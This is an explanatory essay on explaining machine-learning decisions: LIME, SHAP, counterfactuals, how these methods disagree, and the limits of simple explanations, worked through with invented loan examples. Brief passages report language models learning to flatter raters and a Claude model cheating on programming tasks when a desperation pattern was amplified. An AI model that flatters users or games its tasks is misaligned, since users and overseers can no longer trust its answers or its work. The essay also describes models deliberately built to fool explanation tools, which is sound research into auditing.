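The philosophers Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò want organisations to make such choices public. According to a summary by Ganapini (2021), their paper *Transparency as design publicity* starts from the idea that people who ask for explanations of AI mostly want to know what justifies its outcomes. The philosophers doubt that counterfactual explanations can tell them this. "With one fewer missed payment you would have got the loan" describes how the model behaves without justifying that behaviour.

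Their "design explanation" covers the system's goal, the mathematical terms the designers translated it into, and the tests and data they used to check the result. It should also include the values they built in and the trade-offs they made (value transparency), and how well the system meets its aims in actual use (performance transparency). The lender would publish the $8,000, the $2,000, the $1,000 and the line at 0.27, along with how many borrowers above and below the line later defaulted. The applicant, a newspaper or a regulator could then argue that $1,000 is too low a figure for a wrongful refusal.

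This discloses managers' reasons, which are the only reasons in the system that anybody holds. It can't disclose the patterns that emerge from training. Nobody in the pneumonia project decided that asthma should lower the risk, so a statement of the designers' values would not have mentioned it. A careful description of the data might have helped, if it had said that the records showed what happened to patients *after* treatment. For models that people can't judge by intuition, Selbst and Barocas similarly recommend that developers document how they built the model, including the options they rejected, so that others can assess whether they took enough care.

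Ganapini would keep counterfactual explanations alongside design explanations, because counterfactuals help to check whether something has gone wrong. The lender's case supports her view. The lender's published policy is the same for everyone, so if a clerk has wrongly recorded a payment as missed, the applicant can find the error only through an explanation of the individual decision.

### Models that learn from people, and people who learn from a model

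Language models fit the contrast between patterns and reasons less neatly than credit models do, because they learn from human writing. Their basic training still reduces error, in this case in predicting the next piece of text. But the text is full of people giving reasons, and some representation of which considerations support which conclusions helps a model predict how a judge's argument will continue. Developers then train the models further on human judgments about which of two answers is better. This brings in human preferences, along with any pattern that happens to earn approval. If raters like being told they are right, a model may learn to agree with them.

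Some recent research has looked for values and emotions inside these models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models' choices fitted a single consistent ranking better than smaller models' choices did, and the researchers could partly read the ranking from the models' internal activity. Developers would hardly have chosen some of these rankings, such as those that valued lives differently by country. It is less clear how stable the rankings are, since a model's answers to such questions can change with the wording.

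In 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported that one of the company's Claude models has patterns of activity that correspond to emotion concepts such as calm and desperation. When they artificially strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to cheat on programming tasks, so such patterns are among the causes of what it does. The researchers did not claim that the model feels anything, and a concept can affect a decision without the model weighing it as a reason for that decision. Still, the results make it hard to say flatly that machine decisions involve nothing like human values or emotions.

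People can also narrow the gap by learning to use a machine's patterns. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger at chess than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for concepts that people might not know. They kept only concepts that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that were largely absent from human play. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions illustrating the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the last round than in the first.

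The evidence is thin because the study had only four participants and no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. But if the result holds, people can come to understand at least some patterns that no human reasoning produced. The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without having them stated in words. This is closer to how a doctor develops an intuition than to how a loan applicant learns from a letter why she was refused.

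## How are explanations of a model's decisions computed?

When nobody can understand how a lender's model works by inspecting it, the reasons in a refusal letter have to come from a post-hoc explanation. Three methods are widely used to compute one. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on applications similar to the applicant's, SHAP divides the applicant's score among the features, and a counterfactual search looks for a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. All three can work without access to the model's internals, by submitting altered copies of the application and reading the scores.

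### A refusal with a combined penalty

The three-feature credit formula is too easy a test for these methods. It only adds up points, so a missed payment costs 12 points whatever else is on file. In more complex models, the effect of one feature often depends on another. Suppose a second lender's model (also invented) starts every applicant at 70 points and makes these deductions:

- 10 points for low income
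- 10 points for high debt
- a further 15 points for having both low income and high debt
- 5 points for a recent move

The lender approves anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant with all three problems scores 70 − 10 − 10 − 15 − 5 = 30, so the lender refuses her. The extra 15-point deduction might reflect how hard it is to repay debt out of a small income. It applies only to the combination, so a method that gives each feature a single number has to allocate it between the features somehow.

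An explanation program would not see these rules. It could only find out how the model scores each combination:

| Problems on file | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | Approved |
| Recent move | 65 | Approved |
| Low income | 60 | Approved |
| High debt | 60 | Approved |
| Low income, recent move | 55 | Approved |
| High debt, recent move | 55 | Approved |
| Low income, high debt | 35 | Refused |
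| All three | 30 | Refused |

### LIME: a simple formula for one neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A complicated model may behave almost like a weighted sum in the neighbourhood of a single case, much as a winding road looks straight over a few metres. LIME therefore fits a surrogate model to that neighbourhood only:

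1. The program makes many variants of the applicant's file by changing some of its features at random.
2. It asks the model to score each variant.
3. It gives each variant a weight, which is larger the more the variant resembles the original file.
4. It fits a weighted sum with only a few features to these scores, and reports the weights in the sum as the explanation.

In symbols, the program looks for the surrogate g that makes the following total as small as possible, where the sum runs over all variants z:

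Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's score for a variant and g(z) is the surrogate's. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of features. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D² ÷ σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the applicant and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

Suppose the neighbourhood is so narrow that only the applicant and the three variants that differ from her in one feature count. Their scores are 30, 55, 55 and 35. One formula fits all four exactly, if each feature counts as 1 when the problem is present and 0 when it is absent:

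surrogate score = 85 − 25 × (low income) − 25 × (high debt) − 5 × (recent move)

The program would report −25, −25 and −5. The formula works for cases similar to the applicant's, but it gives someone with none of the problems 85 points, whereas the model gives them 70.

A wider neighbourhood changes the answer. If the program uses all eight combinations and halves a combination's weight for each feature that differs, it gets −20 for income, −20 for debt and −5 for the move. If it weights all eight equally, it gets −17.5, −17.5 and −5. Nothing in the lender's model makes one width correct.

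LIME depends on choosing a neighbourhood where a linear function describes the model well, and in practice this often fails. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate matches the model on the variants and reporting the result to the user. The variants are also random, so a second run can give different weights.

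LIME can still be useful when the exact weights don't matter. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The program labelled 94% of test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. A developer can tell from this that the training data need cleaning, whether the weight on "Posting" is 0.1 or 0.2.

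### SHAP: dividing up the score

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied Shapley values to a model's input features under the name SHAP, building on similar earlier methods.

The calculation starts from a baseline, here an applicant with none of the problems and a score of 70, and adds the refused applicant's features one at a time. Adding low income first lowers the score to 60, so income accounts for 10 points. Adding high debt next lowers it to 35, so debt accounts for 25 points, which include the combined penalty because debt was added second. The recent move then lowers the score to 30. If debt is added before income, debt accounts for 10 points and income for 25.

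To avoid favouring either, the method averages each factor's effect over all six possible orders. Low income subtracts 10 points in three of them and 25 in the other three, so its Shapley value is −17.5. High debt also gets −17.5. The recent move subtracts 5 points in every order, so it gets −5. The three values add up to −40, exactly the drop from 70 to 30.

The general formula for the share φ of a feature i is

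φ(i) = Σ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For low income, the empty set gets a weight of 1/3, debt alone 1/6, the move alone 1/6, and debt with the move 1/3. The sum is therefore −10/3 − 25/6 − 10/6 − 25/3, which again comes to −17.5.

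Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The numbers plus a baseline must equal the model's score. An absent feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature's effect rises or stays the same in every combination of the other features, that feature's number must not fall.

They also showed that LIME's kind of regression produces Shapley values with a particular choice of weights. With those weights, the surrogate in the loan example has to match the baseline and the applicant exactly, and the other six combinations count equally. Income gets −17.5 from SHAP and −25 from the narrow surrogate only because the two calculations weight the same eight cases differently.

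An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of features. Three features have eight combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so programs usually score only a sample of them.

### What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

The proof of uniqueness applies only once someone has defined v(S). Most models can't score an application with the income left blank, so the program fills the gap with values from other people, called the reference data. The baseline is then an average score. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanations under the GDPR, includes a declined credit application for which the average "good credit" score was 0.7 and the applicant's features lowered hers to 0.32.

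The choice of baseline can remove a feature from the explanation. Suppose the second lender compares the refused applicant with someone who also has high debt but has neither low income nor a recent move, and who scores 60. High debt now gets 0 because both people have it. Low income gets −25 and the recent move −5, which add up to the 30-point difference. If the other person has low income instead of high debt, income gets 0 and debt gets −25. Both sets of numbers satisfy Lundberg and Lee's conditions. Regulation B gives American lenders a similar choice of comparison group, which could change the main reason in the letter.

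Correlated features cause a further difficulty. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average score among people who share the applicant's values for the features in S. This average is hard to estimate, so programs often fill in the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. If low income and high debt usually occur together, the program then runs the model on many combinations of income and debt that rarely occur. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) warns that the resulting attributions can be misleading.

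A program that avoids the shortcut can attribute part of a score to a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose half of all applicants have both low income and high debt, and the rest have neither. A third model ignores income, starts at 70 points and subtracts 20 for high debt. The average score is 60, and an applicant with both problems gets 50. If the program treats the features as independent, debt correctly gets the whole −10, but the program relies on scores for people with only one of the two problems, and no such people exist. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition, income and debt get −5 each, even though the model ignores income, because anyone who knows that an applicant has low income can infer that she has high debt.

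### Counterfactuals: searching for a different outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations to inform people about automated decisions. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused a loan and told that she would have got it if she earned £45,000. They wanted explanations that help people act, and argued that people can use these without understanding the model.

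The program looks for a file x′ that is as close as possible to the applicant's file x but gets the other decision. With the second lender's cut-off, it solves

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 50

where d measures the distance between the files. With three yes-or-no features, it can simply try every change. Without low income, the applicant scores 55 and gets the loan. Without high debt, she also scores 55 and gets it. Without the recent move, she scores 35 and is still below the line. Removing either of the first two problems gains her 25 points, because the combined penalty disappears as well.

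The program's measure of distance determines which of these two changes is smaller. Suppose she earns $34,000 and needs $40,000 to avoid the "low income" label. She also owes $20,000 and has to reduce that to $15,000 to avoid "high debt". In dollars, paying off $5,000 is a smaller change than earning $6,000 more. In percentages, the income change is smaller, because her income has to rise by 18% while her debt has to fall by 25%. Wachter and colleagues did not settle on one measure. They recommended often giving people several different counterfactuals, and taking into account which features a person can change when choosing them.

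A counterfactual letter is useful as advice only if the recipient can make the change it describes. A program can leave out changes to her age, but it probably has no record that she looks after a sick parent and can't work longer hours, or that her bank forbids early repayment. One change may also involve others. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating a rise in income together with a change of career, so that the letter describes a realistic future.

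*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses another loan applicant to show that an explanation can also mislead someone who needs time to act on it. She is 32 and has $4,000 in her account, and the bank writes to her that she needs $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply when she is 34. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that saving more than $14,000 couldn't hurt. She might also expect the bank to give people in similar circumstances the same advice. In a complex model, all of these assumptions can be false even though the bank's statement was true, and she can't tell from the letter whether they are.

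### Three correct answers

The three methods give the refused applicant these results:

| Method | Low income | High debt | Recent move | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate for the four nearest cases | −25 | −25 | −5 | The effect of each problem while the other two remain |
| Shapley values | −17.5 | −17.5 | −5 | Each problem's share of the drop from 70 to 30 |
| Counterfactual search | 55 without it, approved | 55 without it, approved | 35 without it, refused | Whether removing one problem is enough |

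These results are all correct but easy to misread. A higher income alone would raise the applicant from 30 points to 55, which is enough. But if she sees that low income has a Shapley value of −17.5, she may add 17.5 to her 30 points, get 47.5, and conclude that a higher income alone would not be enough. The surrogate's −25 correctly predicts the effect of raising income alone, but if she used the surrogate to predict the effect of fixing both income and debt, she would expect 80 points and get 65.

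LIME and SHAP both rate income and debt as equally important, and the counterfactual search finds that either change would be enough, so none of the results shows her which change to make. The right advice depends on whether she could more easily earn another $6,000 a year or pay off $5,000 of debt, and the lender's model has no information about that.

### How often do the methods disagree?

When a model has three features and known rules, developers can work out why explanations of its decisions give different numbers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often explanations conflict on realistic models and what people who use the explanations do about it, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*.

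Researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. They considered two explanations to disagree if they picked different top features, put them in a different order, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the result. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

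Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One, from a system called COMPAS that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had only seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants described by 20 features. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

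When the features were whole regions of a photograph, LIME and SHAP ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. Disagreement between methods tended to be similar or weaker for simpler models, which suggests that the methods are least consistent on complex models, the ones that most need explaining.

In a second study, about two dozen researchers and engineers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on, often based on a method's reputation or because the result matched their intuition. Fourteen said they met such conflicts at work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two measured how well the explanations matched the model. These are small numbers, but the reliance on intuition is worrying because an explanation that always matches the developer's expectations can't reveal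 a surprise like the word "Posting".

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline, the same kind of altered inputs and the same definition of an absent feature. Otherwise they calculate different quantities, which need not agree. They can even give a feature opposite signs and both be right. For example, an income of $40,000 counts against an applicant when the baseline is $60,000 but in her favour when it is $30,000. The paper recommends several checks before drawing conclusions from a disagreement, starting with whether both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.

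Developers can also train the model so that different explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to do this that lets developers control the amount of agreement. This may spare them some confusion, but agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful when the model was trained to produce it.

### Explanations that miss what the model uses

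Some explanations are false. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or gender, yet whose LIME and SHAP explanations mostly pointed to harmless features. They used data on defendants, crime in American communities, and German loan applicants. They exploited the fact that both methods rely largely on a model's outputs for artificial people, who may not resemble any real person. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

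The experiment shows that a regulator can't clear a lender of discrimination just because race is missing from the lender's SHAP explanations. It doesn't show how often ordinary explanations hide discrimination, because these models were built to deceive.

A newer method at least partly fixes this fault. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports tests of it on such deceptive models. In one test, SHAP ranked the decoy feature first in 87% of its explanations and race first in 4%. The new method ranked race first in 90.5% and never ranked the decoy in the top three. This is strong evidence that the method works against a known trick, but someone who knew about it might design a model to fool it too.

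An explanation can also change when no one alters the model. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes Ann, a 30-year-old whose application a model rejects. Her age can appear more or less important depending on whether the explanation uses her exact age or the band "under 50". A company that wants to hide the role of age could therefore choose bands that make it look less important.

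*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures the effect more strictly by keeping the classifier fixed and putting one feature, age, into bands. In six test conditions, banding changed the predicted class in at most 5.8% of cases. But in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the condition, the decision stayed the same while the SHAP explanation changed a good deal. Part of this change is legitimate, because with banding SHAP explains the model's answer about a person with a rounded age, compared with others whose ages are also rounded.

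LIME's explanations changed less, but this doesn't make LIME more reliable. Its results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when the researchers repeated the same calculation, and in four of the six conditions the effect of the bands was no larger than this random variation.

Lenders can at least check how much their explanations depend on chance. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes a test in which developers train a model 100 times from different random starting points and compare the resulting SHAP rankings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The test covers each feature's importance across the whole model, so a lender would need a further check on the letters that individual applicants receive.

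### Choosing among valid explanations

Suppose the second lender also sold the refused applicant the credit card on which she ran up her debt. It might prefer to send a letter that attributes the refusal to her income. It could do so without falsifying anything, either by sending the counterfactual about income or by calculating Shapley values against a baseline with high debt, so that debt gets a value of 0.

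Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this freedom makes such explanations unsuitable for many of the disputes in which the law might call for them. When developers debug their own model, everybody wants the most informative explanation, and having several can help. But a refused loan applicant may want to challenge the decision, and the lender has an incentive to give her nothing she can use. They argue that complex models have no single true account of how much each feature contributed, so an outsider often can't prove that the lender chose the wrong one.

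Their examples suggest that a lender can choose from many explanations. Using a common type of black-box model on the German Credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for people who received the same prediction. In another experiment, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for a second model that had made the same decision.

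A regulator could prescribe the method, its settings and the reference data. Bordt and colleagues doubt that anyone can find uniquely reasonable settings, but even an arbitrary rule would stop a lender from choosing a different baseline for each awkward case. The lender could still pick a model whose explanations suit it. The regulator could also require the lender to list every change that would have led to approval by itself, which in the example means both the change in income and the change in debt.

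Bordt and colleagues think an examiner who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women. Such tests are a good way to detect discrimination, and they would have exposed the models that Slack and colleagues built. But they don't help a refused applicant decide what to do next, so a true counterfactual is still useful, even if the lender chose it. Bordt and colleagues' argument also concerns which valid explanation people receive, so it doesn't justify tolerating false ones.

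Two members of that team, Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg, later worked with Günther on a partial remedy. They propose that lenders attach an "explanation card" that states how far an explanation holds. Their sample card comes from a small decision tree trained on German loan data. It advises the applicant to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. It also states that any larger amount would work, that the advice no longer holds if she opens a checking account, and that a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the decision.

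The lender has to calculate these limits, so the applicant no longer has to guess them. If a model is so irregular that the advice holds only within very narrow limits, the card will show that. Günther and colleagues also report that attributions are informative only about sufficiently simple models, so for some models a card may contain little more than a warning. A card also describes only the explanation it comes with, so the refused applicant could receive an accurate card about raising her income and still not learn that paying off $5,000 would have been enough.

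## How simple can an explanation of a complex model be?

An explanation card warns an applicant where the lender's explanation of its model stops being accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that every simple explanation of a black-box model "must be wrong" about some cases. If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be equal to the model, and the lender could use it instead of the model.

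Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model. Suppose a lender explains its neural network with a short decision tree that agrees with the network about 90% of applicants. The tree is wrong about the network's decisions for the other 10%, and Rudin thinks this is enough to make people distrust both the tree and the network. The lender can find these cases by comparing the two models' answers. It is harder to notice when a surrogate gives the same answers as the network but uses different features.

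Rudin's example is COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to its scores, found that the surrogate depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear surrogate can't copy it exactly and might have given race a weight to make up the difference. She would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

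### The complexity gap theorem

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) formulates the dilemma mathematically, using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes f. A model that approves everyone has very low complexity, even if its developers built it as a network with a billion parameters. A table of a million unrelated decisions has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can produce the table without containing most of it.

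Rao treats an explanation as a function g that takes the same inputs as the model f and gives the same kind of output. People can read g if its complexity is at most some limit k. The explanation-error function then gives the smallest error that any readable explanation can achieve:

ε(k) = the lowest error between f and g, over all g with K(g) ≤ k

The error can be the average disagreement over expected inputs or the largest disagreement on any possible input. Raising k never raises ε(k), and the error reaches zero when k equals K(f).

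The complexity gap theorem states that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, f and g give different outputs for at least one input. To prove this, suppose g agreed with f on every input. Then the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

The theorem guarantees very little, because f and g might disagree on only one input, and that input might be unrealistic, such as an applicant aged 212. Nobody can use the theorem to find out how far a particular network could be shortened, because no general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. A network with billions of parameters may compute something that a short program could compute just as well.

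The theorem also applies only to explanations that imitate the whole model. One answer to "Why did you refuse me rather than accept me?" is "With only one missed payment, you would have scored 54." This describes the model's result for just one other application, so it can be short and exactly true however complex the model is.

Another of Rao's theorems concerns larger errors in explaining a model that takes yes-or-no inputs and has a randomly chosen answer for each combination of them. According to the theorem, almost any explanation gets at least a quarter of the combinations wrong unless it is nearly as long as the full table of answers. This can't be right as stated, because an explanation could list the correct answers for 60% of the combinations, say "no" to the rest, and be wrong about only around 20%. The proof's counting argument does work for explanations up to about 18% of the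 table's length, so it still shows that nobody can summarise a patternless model briefly. But lenders train their models to find patterns, so real models should be easier to summarise.

An explanation has to be simple enough for its audience to follow without oversimplifying the model's essential features, a problem Arrieta and colleagues call the approximation dilemma. In practice, it matters which cases the explanation gets wrong and how often.

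### From 100 cells to 10 billion

Rao also estimates how long an explanation of the whole model must be if some error is acceptable. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1, and the score never changes by more than the distance the inputs move. Someone could then divide the possible inputs into a grid and write down one score for each cell. With a tolerance of 0.1 and cells 0.1 wide, two inputs need 10 × 10 = 100 cells, which fit on a page. Ten inputs need 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, cells.

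In general, the number of cells is roughly (L ÷ δ) to the power of d, where L is the fastest rate at which the score can change, δ is the tolerance and d is the number of inputs. This simplified count is somewhat too low for ten inputs, because the corners of a ten-dimensional cell are farther from its centre than those of a square. Rao's proof uses 16 steps along each input to guarantee the tolerance everywhere, which makes about 1.1 trillion cells.

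A grid is often longer than necessary, though. If the score is the average of the ten inputs, one sentence can replace the entire grid. Rao offers a second theorem as confirmation that the exponential growth is unavoidable, but that theorem requires the explanation's length to grow only about in proportion to the number of inputs. The grid therefore shows how long an explanation can get when a model's score rises and falls irregularly from cell to cell.

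Most of the grid also contains no real applicants. A lender with 100,000 past applicants can fill at most 100,000 of the 10 billion cells. Rao shows that if the data lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions than there are inputs, the number of cells depends on the number of dimensions of the surface. With 1,000 inputs and data near a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in the number of cells would be 10 instead of 1,000. The resulting explanation may be wrong about people far from the surface, such as an applicant with a very high income and no bank account.

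### Why one decision is easier to explain

An applicant needs to understand only her own part of the grid. Rao argues that the length of this local explanation grows only with the logarithm of L × r ÷ δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood around her. Inside that neighbourhood, the score can't differ from hers by more than L × r. If L × r is below the tolerance δ, a single number is accurate enough for everyone in the neighbourhood.

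The proof is convincing only for neighbourhoods that small. For larger ones, Rao proposes a short program that finds the applicant's cell and returns its score, but doesn't count the space needed to store all the scores. Even in a small neighbourhood, such an explanation would amount to "people like you score about 0.4", which is accurate but doesn't explain why she scored 0.4.

A useful local explanation has to show what would change the score. LIME's weights do this, and they gave a short, accurate explanation for the applicant the second lender refused, but it held only for cases close to hers.

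Individual decisions by a large model can also have short explanations. In the earlier decision tree with more than a million end points, for example, the 20 answers that lead to a decision are a completely faithful explanation of it, because the model used them to decide. But the applicant can't tell from them what the tree would do with her neighbour's application, which may follow another path.

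### One sentence or 1,024 leaves

How simple an explanation is also depends on the form it has to take. Suppose a machine receives ten bits, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if the number of ones is odd. This rule, known as parity, takes one sentence to state, and anyone who can count can apply it.

Now suppose a regulator requires a decision tree that checks one bit at a time. *Lecture Notes on Evasiveness of Graph Properties* explains why the tree can never stop early. If it stopped before checking some bit, it would give the same output when that bit changed, but changing one bit always turns an odd number of ones into an even number, or the reverse. Every path therefore has to check all ten bits, and the tree needs 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, end points, called leaves. For the same reason, any explanation that mentions only some of the bits, such as "bits 1, 4 and 7 were ones", is compatible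 with both "yes" and "no".

Attributions do no better. A weighted sum fitted to all 1,024 cases gives every bit a weight of zero. When the answer is "yes" (counted as 1), Shapley values calculated against the average of all cases give each bit 0.05, because the average is 0.5 and the ten bits share the difference equally. Yet changing any one bit would move the answer from 1 to 0. A counterfactual search would correctly list all ten of these changes, and someone who saw the list might guess the rule.

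*Fourier Growth of Parity Decision Trees* (2021) studies a different kind of tree, in which each question can test whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Such a tree avoids the problem because it needs only one question about all ten bits.

Kolmogorov complexity hides these differences because a general programming language can express all of these forms. Switching between such languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for a program of a billion bits, but it could be longer than a short explanation such as a refusal letter. A short program may also be very hard for a person to understand.

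How short an explanation can be depends partly on the concepts its reader already has. The parity rule is short for a reader who knows the word "odd", and a refusal letter can be short if the applicant knows what a debt-to-income ratio is. Teaching people a concept can therefore make later explanations shorter, as may have happened when the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

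Parity is an artificial rule, but attributions can also mislead people about ordinary models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether people can tell from an attribution how the model would respond to a change in one feature.

Their main theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method meets Lundberg and Lee's condition that its numbers plus the baseline equal the model's output. A linear method gives each feature the number it would get alone whenever the model adds up a separate effect for each feature. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the case.

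The theorem also requires a flexible family of models, such as neural networks that can join straight segments into almost any shape. It requires the baseline to include cases outside the neighbourhood the person is asking about.

Models with a single feature, income, can show why the theorem holds. Suppose an applicant who earns $40,000 scores 42, and the baseline is someone who earns $60,000 and scores 52. A complete method must attribute −10 to her income, since income is the only feature. In one model, the score rises steadily between the two incomes, so a raise of $2,000 lifts her score to 43. In another, the score first dips to 41 at $42,000 and then climbs to 52 at $60,000. The attribution is −10 in both models, even though the same raise would help her under the first and hurt her under the second.

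Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs always exist under these conditions. For any attribution and any two ways the model might behave near the applicant, there are two models that share the attribution, one behaving each way. Someone who has only the attribution therefore can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss at telling which way the model behaves.

The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't apply to linear models, for which the attributions are exactly right. A lender could also force its model never to lower a score when income rises. That would rule out the model with the dip, and the applicant would know that a raise couldn't lower her score.

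Two further results suggest that failures also occur in models that weren't specially built. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a family of simple formulas, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for one choice of x and baseline. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions revealed if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better on tables, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

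These failures can affect serious decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain entry requirements had no effect on the measured result. Under the theorem's conditions, a value near zero doesn't establish that a requirement had no effect.

Their alternative is to query the model directly, for example by resubmitting the application with a higher income. Checking for sensitivity to several features at once takes more work. In their example with ten pixels, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a change of more than 1% in the output at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This works only if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

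*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Roughly, two equally accurate models may rely on correlated features to different degrees. One might give income more weight than debt, while the other does the reverse. If a lender's retraining replaces one model with the other, a faithful ranking will change. A stable ranking will be wrong about one of the models unless it leaves income and debt unranked, which a refusal letter could do by saying that the two counted together.

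### Using a readable model in the first place

Rudin concludes that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, rather than explaining black boxes, since interpretable models supply their own faithful explanations. The usual objection is that this would reduce accuracy. DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI programme included a chart in which the most accurate kinds of model were the hardest to explain. Rudin points out that the chart had no numbers on its axes and was not based on data.

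Her best-known counterexample is a set of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts arrest for people who match any of three rules and no arrest for everyone else. It found the rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces that share by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules had about the same rates of true and false alarms as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

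Complexity also makes data-entry errors more likely. Rudin notes that if the people who enter those factors get 1% of them wrong, more than half of all defendants will have at least one error in their file.

The comparison is weaker evidence about machine learning than it may seem, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and its makers keep it secret. Rudin also cites a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. An interpretable additive model did as well as the black boxes and won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. Reading the models and then correcting the data improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

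Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results. For a limited amount of data, there are usually many models that are about equally accurate, which she calls a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can read. She presents this as a theory. Even if it is correct, the readable model isn't easy to find, because searching for the best short set of rules is a hard computational problem.

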